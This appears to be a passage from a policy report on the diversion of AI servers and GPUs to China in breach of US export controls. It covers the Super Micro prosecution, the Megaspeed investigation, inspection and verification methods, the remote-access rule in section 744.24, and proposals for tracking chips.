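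Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the charges announced in March. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, although *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported a deal in October. Under the agreement, Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it. The court has set sentencing for September 8, 2027.

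Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Sun's plea does not prove the account below, which remains an allegation against Liaw and Chang.

The indictment does not charge Super Micro. In a statement quoted in The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use*, the company said the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. Its chief executive wrote in a letter to stakeholders (Supermicro, 2026) that the company appeared to be a victim, and that the schemes had deceived federal authorities and its compliance team.

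### One customer's orders

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly diverted this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

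The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents that named Company-1 as the end user. The documents therefore listed the same company as buyer and end user, leaving no mismatch for a screening program or a reviewer to notice. They also gave Super Micro no reason to ask for another name, whereas an invoice to a reseller would have.

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the reading of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for its servers.

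According to the indictment, compliance staff noticed the most visible red flag and stopped shipments, but colleagues with an interest in the sales got the shipments moving again. If that is right, Rybicki, an outside observer quoted in Fortune (2026), was somewhat unfair to the staff in saying that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme.

A call to the data center, as BIS recommends, might have exposed the leases.

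### The August 2025 count

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 and recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China, and that the inspectors saw non-working replicas in a warehouse Company-1 had rented. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replicas during the scheme.

According to the indictment, as KION reports, one of the auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 and received photographs and videos of the staged servers. Even if the photographs were genuine pictures of the warehouse, the person who chose what to photograph was allegedly part of the scheme.

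Even a correct count would have had to be compared with the total number of servers Super Micro had sold to Company-1. At the average price in the Earthmade case, about $281,000, 2,107 servers would have cost about $590 million, less than a quarter of the $2.5 billion. Newer servers cost more, so the real share may have been higher, and the auditors may have meant to inspect only some of the orders. But an audit report should state how many servers the buyer has received and where the ones not counted are.

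The servers' location in a warehouse should also have raised a question, because expensive AI hardware loses value while it sits unused. A buyer whose data center is late may have to store servers for a few months, but it should be able to name the data center and its opening date. If the 2,107 machines drew as much power as H200 servers, they would have needed about 21 megawatts. A power company or data center operator would know whether Company-1 had ordered that much electricity.

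### The Commerce inspection

In December 2025, Commerce Department officials came to check Company-1's purchases. Shortly before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas from the August audit and onto their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work on December 18. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, AsiaOne reports.

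It is unclear whether officials were deceived during the inspection. The Department of Justice describes an "attempt to pass" it, while Super Micro's chief executive says the schemes deceived federal authorities. A grand jury indicted the three men only three months later, and BIS helped lead the investigation, so officials either had doubts by December or developed them soon after.

The video was much better evidence than the labels because it showed people preparing the objects that the officials were about to inspect. A warehouse's camera footage from the days before an inspection can therefore be more useful than photographs taken during it, provided the inspector gets the footage from someone other than the buyer, such as the landlord or a security company.

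### What a serial-number count proves

A serial number identifies a server but does not prove that it is genuine. Anyone who has handled the server or its invoice can know the number, and a sticker with the number looks the same on a real server as on a replica. An inspector who matches 2,107 labels to the sales list has confirmed that the labels are in the building, but the servers they are attached to could still be replicas.

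| Evidence | What it shows | Would it expose a replica? |
|---|---|---|
| End-user documents and leases | What the buyer or its helpers claimed | No |
| Photographs and videos from the buyer | Objects that looked like servers were in front of a camera | No |
| A count of boxes | The number of boxes at the site | No |
| A count of serial-number labels | The labels match the seller's list | No |
| A look inside the machine | Whether it has parts that look like GPUs | Probably |
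| Switching the machine on | Whether it works and what hardware it reports | Yes, if it is non-working |
| A cryptographic test | A particular genuine GPU answered | Yes |
| A timed computing job | The machine has the expected computing power | Yes |

The company's August count and the preparations for the December inspection both concerned boxes, labels and the outside of machines. The replicas described in the indictment did not work, so switching one on would have shown that it was fake.

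A matching count can be weak evidence that a buyer has kept its servers. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a buyer has diverted them. An honest buyer's labels match the list 98% of the time, because someone occasionally misplaces a machine. A buyer who has staged the warehouse produces matching labels 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a matching count lowers the probability of diversion from 20% to only about 19.5%. If the inspector instead tests whether the servers work, and staged servers pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 1.3%. These rates are invented, but the result depends mainly on how easily a dishonest buyer can pass.

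Counting the servers can still catch ordinary problems, such as a buyer who has lost track of its servers or who sold some of them without preparing for a visit. Serial numbers are also more informative when a second source reports them. If customs officers in Hong Kong seize a server with a serial number that an auditor recently recorded in a Malaysian warehouse, either the server has moved or at least one of the two labels is on the wrong machine.

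Repair records could provide such a second source. Nvidia told CRN that it gives diverted systems no service or support (*Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). A customer running thousands of AI servers would presumably request some spare parts or technical help. If it never does, it may no longer have the servers, though it may also have technicians skilled enough not to need help.

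### Cryptographic identity

A stronger check uses a secret that a label cannot contain. Nvidia's recent data center GPUs, including the H100, have a built-in cryptographic key that customers can use to check that the hardware is genuine. An inspector could use it as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. During the inspection, the inspector's laptop sends the GPU a new random number.
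3. The GPU signs the number with its secret key, which never leaves the chip.
4. The laptop checks the signature with the public key and looks up the GPU on the list of those sold to this buyer.

A replica cannot produce the signature because it has no key. A recording of an earlier answer also fails, because the random number is different each time. The test identifies the GPU rather than its case, so it would also detect a real server whose GPUs someone had replaced.

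The last step depends on the seller's records. If the seller has only the server's serial number, a valid signature proves that the GPU is genuine but not that it belongs to the shipment in question. To show that, the manufacturer would have to link each GPU's certificate to a server, and the seller would have to link the server to a sale.

The inspector also has to know that the answer came from the server in the room. A GPU in another country could sign the same number if the server were connected to it over a network. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from the network and connect to it with a trusted laptop and cable. A valid result shows where the GPU was at that moment, but the buyer could still move it the next day.

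### A live workload test

An inspector can also give the server a computing job and time it. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations. With 20,000 rows, that is 16 trillion operations, and 10,000 such multiplications take 1.6 × 10¹⁷. At its theoretical peak of 989.5 trillion operations a second, one H200 would need:

(1.6 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (9.895 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 162 seconds

In practice it would take somewhat longer. A computer that performs 1 trillion operations a second would need almost two days. The inspector can choose the numbers on the spot, so nobody can prepare the answers. The inspector can also check a few results with far less computing than it took to produce them.

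This test measures computing power without identifying the machine. A buyer could pass it by moving one genuine server from room to room or by using hardware from another supplier. The cryptographic test identifies the GPU but doesn't measure its computing power, because signing a number takes little computation. Together, the tests would show that particular GPUs from the sales list are present and working, but not who normally uses them.

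### Testing a sample

Testing all 2,107 servers would be slow, particularly in a warehouse without much power. The inspector can test a random sample instead. If a share *p* of the machines are replicas and the inspector tests *n* of them:

probability of finding at least one replica ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10% of the servers are replicas, testing 20 of them will turn up at least one replica about 88% of the time. If all of them are replicas, as prosecutors allege was essentially the case here, one test is enough. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, since a buyer with five real ones would offer those.

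Reviews of paperwork can also miss diversion. In 2024, a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of diversion, according to Fortune (2026). The alleged scheme was already running. If 10% of a company's transactions involved diversion, a random sample of 11 would include none of them about 31% of the time. That percentage is only an illustration, because Fortune does not say how the board member chose the 11. False end-user documents could also have made a diverted sale look normal.

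Better tests would help honest buyers too. According to the House bill, inconclusive or failed end-use checks can lead BIS to put companies on its watch lists by mistake. A company that has moved its servers to another building could show that it still has the GPUs by having them sign a number there.

At the current pace, 20 officers could make about 2,900 checks a year instead of 1,620. That would make it harder for a buyer to avoid a visit. But if the officers mostly read labels, the extra visits would do little to catch a buyer who had prepared for them. Training officers to spend an afternoon testing ten machines properly may be more useful than having them count 2,000.

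### Does the insider make the case untypical?

Liaw was probably more senior than most people accused of helping a diversion scheme. According to Fortune (2026), he returned to Super Micro as an adviser in 2021 after resigning earlier, became a senior executive again in 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. A compliance employee who held up Company-1's orders was therefore obstructing sales that a co-founder and director allegedly wanted.

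Outsiders usually lack this kind of influence. No insider is known to have intervened in the Georgia case, where the first sale fell through after the chipmaker could not verify the end user. The other four American companies discussed earlier also allegedly obtained their GPUs without help from inside the manufacturer, as far as the public charges show. This suggests that an ordinary buyer would find it harder to get past a company's auditors than the Super Micro case implies.

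But the Super Micro case may not be unique. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees, over a separate set of servers, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Those charges are also allegations. Two cases cannot show how often insiders are involved, especially since investigators may find it easier to build a case when employees have left messages on their phones.

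Constantin reports that Super Micro's independent directors also investigated, and that in August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Even if that is right, a company can rely less on any one executive's honesty. The compliance department can report directly to the board, choose auditors without consulting sales staff, and require the board's approval before anyone lifts a hold. Auditors should also pay for their own hotels and entertainment.

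These changes would address the lifted holds and the friendly auditor, but not the weakness of the labels. The Commerce officials did not work for Super Micro, so Liaw and Chang had no authority over them. Preparing for their visit allegedly took only control of the warehouse, replicas and the right stickers. A dishonest buyer could have all three without knowing anyone at the manufacturer.

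## Resellers and data centers in Asia, and remote use of the chips

The declared buyer in the Super Micro case was a company in Southeast Asia, and much of the hardware in the other US prosecutions passed through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. American officials can ask to see a warehouse there, but they need the local police, who enforce local law, to search it or arrest anyone.

### How US duties reach a foreign reseller

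On paper, the duties travel with the server through every reexport and in-country transfer. Makers often also write them into their contracts with distributors.

Both the rules and the contracts are hard to enforce. The server maker in Texas can stop supplying the distributor in Singapore, but it usually has no claim against the reseller in Malaysia. US prosecutors can charge the reseller's owner, but the charge has little effect unless the owner travels to a country that will extradite them. Extradition treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. Selling a server without an American license may not be a crime where the reseller is, but lying to a supplier to get the server usually is.

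Singapore's government said in February 2025 that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade them. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to customers with a billing address in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect goods shipped directly between other countries, such as from Taiwan to Malaysia.

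### The Singapore fraud case

In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors used local law to charge two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with defrauding the companies that supplied the servers. According to the charges, the two Singaporeans conspired in 2024 to tell suppliers falsely that the servers would go only to the authorized end users. The Chinese national allegedly lied to a supplier about the end user in 2023.

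K. Shanmugam, then minister for home affairs and law, said the authorities had acted on an anonymous tip. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro, probably contained Nvidia chips and were worth about $390 million. Companies in Singapore had sent them on to Malaysia, and Shanmugam did not know whether they had stayed there.

In a fraud case, the prosecutors have to prove that the accused lied to the suppliers, but they don't have to prove that the servers reached China. This gives the end-user statement a value beyond its role in US rules, because a local court can punish a false one. If a supplier never asks who will use the goods, the buyer may never tell a lie that the court can punish. But a conviction would show only that the named user was false, and the real user could remain unknown.

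The charges are allegations. In June 2025 the court adjourned the case until August because the police wanted more time to review documents and were waiting for information from abroad.

### The Taiwan indictment

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in a case involving 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers (57%) went to China, which would be 592 GPUs at eight per server. As of December 2026, the charges remain allegations.

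Under the sales rules the prosecutors described, any order of more than eight servers required a visit to the buyer's site. Unless somebody ignored the rule, the sale of the 130 servers must have involved at least one visit or at least 17 separate orders. An auditor could have noticed a series of small orders from the sales records alone.

If the other 56 servers stayed with the declared buyer, an inspector could have walked into a working server room and gone home satisfied. Such a buyer needs no replicas. A better method is to pick serial numbers from the seller's list and ask to see those machines. With 74 of 130 missing, three numbers chosen at random would all turn out to be present only about 8% of the time:

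(56 ÷ 130) × (55 ÷ 129) × (54 ÷ 128) ≈ 0.08

### Megaspeed

The largest known investigation of a single buyer concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the company reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 onward, including more than 136,000 GPUs. That is about $35,000 per GPU. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. For the same number of GPUs, that would be about $88,000 each, so the larger figure may include orders that Megaspeed never received.

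EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the US government's account of the investigation:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department identifies possible diversion and opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents inspect a site in Singapore together with local law enforcement |
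| Afterwards | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

The account describes an investigation, not charges. It contains no allegation of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials and no information on what the agents found in Singapore.

Megaspeed has said that it follows US export rules. In October 2025, Nvidia said that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. It described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud company of a kind that US rules allowed. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. That is compatible with its statement, since a seller may stop deliveries because of an investigation before it has any evidence of its own. The word "small" is harder to reconcile with 136,000 GPUs. If they were all in eight-GPU H200 servers, they would fill 17,000 machines and draw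 about 173 megawatts.

Congress is examining how officials handled the case. In November 2026 the senior Democrats on two House committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. They wanted documents and answers by December 1. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress starting that day, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026).

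### Nvidia's customer vetting

Nvidia sold to Megaspeed for about two years and stopped in 2025, only after the government had asked for the records. Nvidia may have had its own doubts by then, but the public timeline shows no sign of them. By October 2026, US officials had reportedly pointed out gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

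In November 2026, Nvidia announced that its board had set up a permanent committee to oversee national security policy, export compliance and trade risk. The company also created the posts of chief compliance officer, chief security officer and vice president for global intelligence and national security, all reporting to the chief executive (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). This puts compliance staff in a better position to stop a sale, though the chief executive is also responsible for revenue. The board committee would help only if it hears from compliance staff directly.

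The most important change for tracking hardware concerns "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia, ulusal güvenlik ve ihracat kontrollerine uyum programlarını genişletiyor* reports that Nvidia will ask neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS checks. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) says the requirement applies to new foreign cloud providers and adds that Nvidia plans on-site checks after shipment.

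This could fill the largest gap in the seller's file, which normally ends at delivery. A location report from last week is better evidence of where a GPU is than an installation address from two years ago. According to AiSeek, Nvidia says the software is running on more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the number is growing. But a buyer who plans to smuggle its GPUs could turn the software off. Nvidia would then know that a GPU had stopped reporting, which is a good reason to send an inspector, though the machine could also be in storage or under repair.

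Nvidia also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a complaint that this "will definitely hurt business". The requirement concerns a provider's customers, so it would apply even if every GPU stayed at the location listed in the paperwork.

### A correct record of the wrong thing

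Suppose a data center operator in Manila buys 100 H200 servers. The end-user statement correctly names the operator and the building, and an inspector could check every server and find it in place. Meanwhile, an AI company in Beijing rents the servers over the internet and trains its models on them.

Nobody in this example has diverted any hardware or lied about it. The seller's file lists the company that received the servers and runs them, so it correctly identifies the end user as the export papers use the term. But the file contains no information about who benefits from the computing.

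Before November 2026, such an arrangement was generally lawful. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. Operators still had to watch for weapons and military-intelligence uses, but the company's Beijing headquarters did not by itself make the contract unlawful.

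Remote use of overseas chips had become important to Chinese AI companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips in overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Even records that tracked every GPU perfectly would then leave out a large share of the Chinese users.

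### What section 744.24 does

The new control on remote use is section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer restricted GPUs anywhere in the world if three conditions hold:

- The seller knows that the GPUs are for a data center.
- The data center will give companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, direct or indirect access to its computing power.
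- That access will exceed 12 million aggregate TPP.

"Knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability. A distributor selling to the Manila operator therefore has to consider the operator's customers, who are one step beyond the end user. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The control can also apply long after the sale, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer even if nobody moves the machine. If the operator in Manila bought its 100 servers for Philippine customers and later wants to rent all of them to a company in Shenzhen, the operator needs a license first. The Bureau of Industry and Security says data center owners and "other" parties making the transfer may also need a license.

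Operators that already served such customers above the threshold when the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a license. Those that continue without a license face "future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new hardware.

Morrison Foerster points out that the usual exemption for small amounts of US content does not apply, so a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the export control by building restricted American GPUs into a larger machine.

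### Twelve million TPP in GPUs

To convert the threshold, an operator divides 12 million by the TPP of one GPU. For the H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore rent up to 757 H200s to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit. The values for the Blackwell chips below are approximate and are based on Nvidia's advertised speeds without sparsity.

| GPU | TPP | GPUs needed to exceed the threshold | Eight-GPU servers |
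|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 | 42 |
| B300 | About 54,000 | About 223 | 28 |

The 74 servers in the Taiwanese indictment would exceed the threshold more than twice over.

Only the computing power available to companies from Macau and the D:5 countries counts toward the threshold. A data center with 10,000 H200s can rent 700 of them to Chinese customers and the rest to anyone else without reaching it. The word "aggregate" suggests that the operator has to add its Chinese customers together, so two customers with 400 H200s each would together reach the threshold.

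TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing, and a customer below the threshold can achieve a lot by waiting. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. On 700 H200s that would take about 166 days:

2,788,000 ÷ (700 × 24) ≈ 166

V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and developers now use much larger clusters. The threshold should therefore slow the leading Chinese companies considerably while still allowing substantial work. A limit on GPU-hours per year would be closer to what BIS wants to restrict, but the operator would have to keep a running total for each customer.

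### Linked data centers

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. Section 744.24 therefore also counts "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose an operator rents 300 H200s to Chinese companies at each of three sites. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the operator needs a license.

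Almost all data centers are connected to the internet, and many cloud companies let customers copy data between sites. Whether these connections make the sites a unified whole depends on how the operator runs them. The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could do this to obey the rule or to get around it, and its network diagrams might look the same in both cases.

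### Who is behind the account

The license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. But BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check more broadly, for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from Macau or a D:5 country. If a data center's customer is a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese investor holding 5%, the operator should find out about the stake, even though it would not normally put the start-up's headquarters in China.

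Checking who owns a customer is no easier for a cloud operator than for a distributor. A company in Beijing could rent computing power through a new firm in Singapore with local directors. Such a firm may even be easier to set up than a front that buys servers, because it needs no warehouse, freight forwarder or customs papers. The operator's customer could also resell the computing power. The rule covers indirect access, but the operator has to learn about it from the customer or infer it from unusual payments and logins.

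An operator has one advantage over a hardware distributor, which is that its relationship with the customer continues. It can ask new questions every month and switch off the service if the answers are unsatisfactory, whereas a distributor that becomes suspicious after delivery cannot disable the server.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS says these do not pose the same national security threat. According to EconoTimes, an operator must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use the exclusion.

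The exclusion therefore depends on the purpose of the computing, which a customer can change from one hour to the next. The operator can see how many GPUs a customer uses, how much power they draw and how they exchange data. Training a large model often keeps thousands of GPUs busy and in constant communication for weeks, while the load on a system that answers app users usually rises and falls with the time of day. But training a recommender system can look much like training a language model.

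The operator could inspect the programs, but many customers would refuse. Recent Nvidia GPUs can also encrypt a customer's work so that the operator can't read it. An operator will probably have to combine the customer's signed description with usage patterns and keep records of both.

### The operator's new file

To show that it complied with the rule, an operator will need records that most sellers of hardware never had:

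| What the operator must establish | Useful record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's headquarters and owners | Register extracts, ownership chart, signed statement | A front company can pass |
| Anyone who gets access through the customer | List of the customer's own users | The list comes from the customer |
| Computing power supplied | Daily log of GPUs by model and customer | None, if the operator is honest |
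| Links between sites | Network and scheduling records | "Linked" is open to interpretation |
| Use as a recommender system | Customer's description, usage data | The use can change within hours |

Cloud companies already have much of this information, because they have to know which customer used which machines, and for how long, to bill them. Their logs are updated as the machines are used, while a seller's file describes a plan made before delivery. If the customer's name is genuine, such a log comes closer than any export document to a record of who uses restricted GPUs.

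BIS will not automatically receive most of this information. It gets some from license applications and from operators that use the recommender exclusion, and has to ask for the rest. An operator that stays at 700 H200s may never file anything. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the separate exclusion for American companies in the five-country license requirement depends on monthly reports. But those reports cover hardware going to American companies, which can have foreign tenants of their own.

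### Objections to the rule

Operators can complain that BIS changed the rules after they invested. For 17 years its published position allowed them to rent computing power to customers in China, and some built data centers on that basis. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier such arrangements were legal. The complaint is strong if BIS intends to punish past contracts, but weaker against limits on future service, because companies had known for years that officials wanted to close the gap.

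The timetable is harder to defend. Johnson explains that BIS issued an "interim final" rule, which took effect without the usual prior public consultation. Comments close on January 19, 2027, only 29 days before existing operators need their licenses. An operator may have to apply or end a contract before it knows whether BIS will change the threshold or the definition of linked sites.

Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients under the new rule could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nvidia's own revenue test, from earlier that month, was much looser than the rule. A provider with 100,000 H200s that earned 49% of its revenue from China would pass, but it might be renting about 49,000 GPUs to Chinese companies, about 65 times what section 744.24 allows without a license.

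Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba said it could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad. These statements are evidence that the rule works as intended, at least at first. Lau also argued that Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on Chinese chips. If that happens, American sellers and cloud operators will hold fewer records about them, because their hardware and rented computing will come from companies that don't have to screen their customers.

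President Trump added to the uncertainty on November 20, when he said the United States would not let data centers go abroad because China would end up with all of them, according to EconoTimes. The rule published the day before allows data centers abroad, with a license where one is required. Trump said he had not yet briefed his officials.

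## How much diversion the records miss, and proposals to extend them

Prosecutions show only the diversion that investigators found and believed they could prove. They rarely cover sales that screening stopped, because a distributor that turns down a suspicious order usually has no duty to tell anyone. The Georgia orders, which fell through but still led to charges, are an exception. A rise in prosecutions could mean that smuggling has increased or that more agents are looking for it.

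The cases that investigators find may also be unrepresentative. Suppose smugglers send 100 shipments through front companies in the United States and 100 through resellers abroad. Investigators can subpoena American banks, sellers and carriers, so they find 30 of the American shipments but only three of the others. American fronts account for 91% of the known shipments but only half of the total. The actual public record may well have the same bias, since most of the detailed evidence comes from US courts.

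Sometimes the evidence of diversion concerns the chips' user. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter controls. If that report is right, investigators know the user and have to find the seller, as they do with missile parts. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

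### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide mainly because the center relied largely on public reports about smuggling and had to judge how much of the trade those reports had missed.

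The table converts the quantities in the charged cases into GPUs for comparison. Where prosecutors gave only a value, it assumes that each server held eight GPUs and cost about $281,000, the average price in one of Earthmade's orders. All the figures except Hao Global's are allegations.

| Case | Quantity that reached China, according to prosecutors | Approximate number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Servers worth at least $510 million | 14,500 |
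| Earthmade Computer | Servers worth more than $300 million | 8,500 |
| Hao Global | GPUs worth about $50 million | 1,400 |
| Taiwanese indictment | 74 servers | 592 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | 400 |

The total is about 25,000 GPUs, which is 18% of the think tank's median estimate, two and a half times the low end of its range, and 8% of 300,000.

None of these percentages is a detection rate. The estimate covers 2024, while the $510 million in the Super Micro case covers a few weeks in 2025. Newer servers also cost more than $281,000, which would mean fewer GPUs for the same money. But the declared buyer in that case bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and if all of them went to China, the total in the table would rise to about 82,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone reportedly acquired more than 136,000 GPUs, nearly as many as the median estimate. Nobody has charged the company, and its chips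 may never have left their permitted locations, but the outcome of that investigation could change the percentages greatly.

Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing two independent lists of smuggling networks. If prosecutors know of 20 networks, journalists know of 15, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is:

20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Biologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that being on one list does not make a network more likely to be on the other. But journalists and prosecutors follow each other's work, and both probably notice the largest networks first, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A list built from trade records, like the one C4ADS made of 50 shipments, would be more independent.

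### Seven ways to extend the records

Lawmakers, researchers and companies have suggested or tried various ways to fill the gaps. Several could use the same data.

| Measure | Who would enter the data | Who could check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers at every sale | Each seller | The manufacturer, from its production list | A few minutes per server |
| Reports of resales | The owner who sells the hardware | The next owner, or an inspector | Reaching thousands of small owners |
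| Central chip registry | Manufacturers, sellers and owners | BIS, by looking for conflicting entries | A secure database and staff to run it |
| Pooled screening data | Distributors | The other distributors, or BIS | Legal risk, and time to correct mistakes |
| Statements for large domestic sales | The buyer, through the seller | The seller, or BIS by visiting the site | Some paperwork for honest buyers |
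| Rewards for informants | Employees, drivers, warehouse workers | BIS investigators | Rewards, and staff to read the tips |
| Location verification | The chip or the data center | The manufacturer or BIS | Software, and follow-up when a chip is silent |

Cost is a weak objection to recording serial numbers for servers. If an employee who costs the company $60 an hour takes ten minutes to scan the numbers of a server and its eight GPUs, that adds $10 to a sale of about $281,000. A shop that sells one gaming card at a time would notice the cost more. But serial numbers alone would probably not have changed the outcome of the Super Micro case, where someone allegedly moved the right stickers onto replicas. They would be more useful for tracing loose GPUs that customs officers seize.

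**Resale reports.** These would fill the gap that opens after an honest first sale. In the earlier model, where 5% of servers move to a new user each year, only 75% of files still name the current user after five years. If owners reported three out of five moves, that would rise to about 88%:

0.97 × (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.88

Smugglers would not report their own resales, so a duty to report them would probably not have changed the four American front-buyer cases. Small owners may not report either, because they have never heard of the duty. Rewarding registration would work better than penalizing owners who don't register. Car owners register their cars partly because they cannot legally drive them otherwise, and a manufacturer could similarly offer warranty service and software updates only to registered owners. Nvidia has taken a step in this direction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking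 of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

A central registry would combine serial numbers and resale reports. If the seller and buyer both had to confirm each transfer, BIS could see when two companies claimed the same GPU. Comparing the number of GPUs registered to a buyer with the buyer's power supply could have raised questions about Megaspeed earlier. The same comparison could have exposed the false leases in the Super Micro case, but only if somebody had asked the landlord or the power company. Otherwise the buyer's entries in the registry would have been consistent even though its servers were in China.

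The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, contains a modest version of this idea. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that section 6(c) of the text a House committee passed in March 2026 would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, wants the record to be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking compliance with an international treaty later.

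Privacy advocates and companies can object that a registry, like any central database of large clusters, would attract spies. But BIS already holds the names and addresses in export filings and license applications, and it could limit the damage from a theft by storing locations separately from serial numbers and logging every search.

### Other sellers, American buyers and informants

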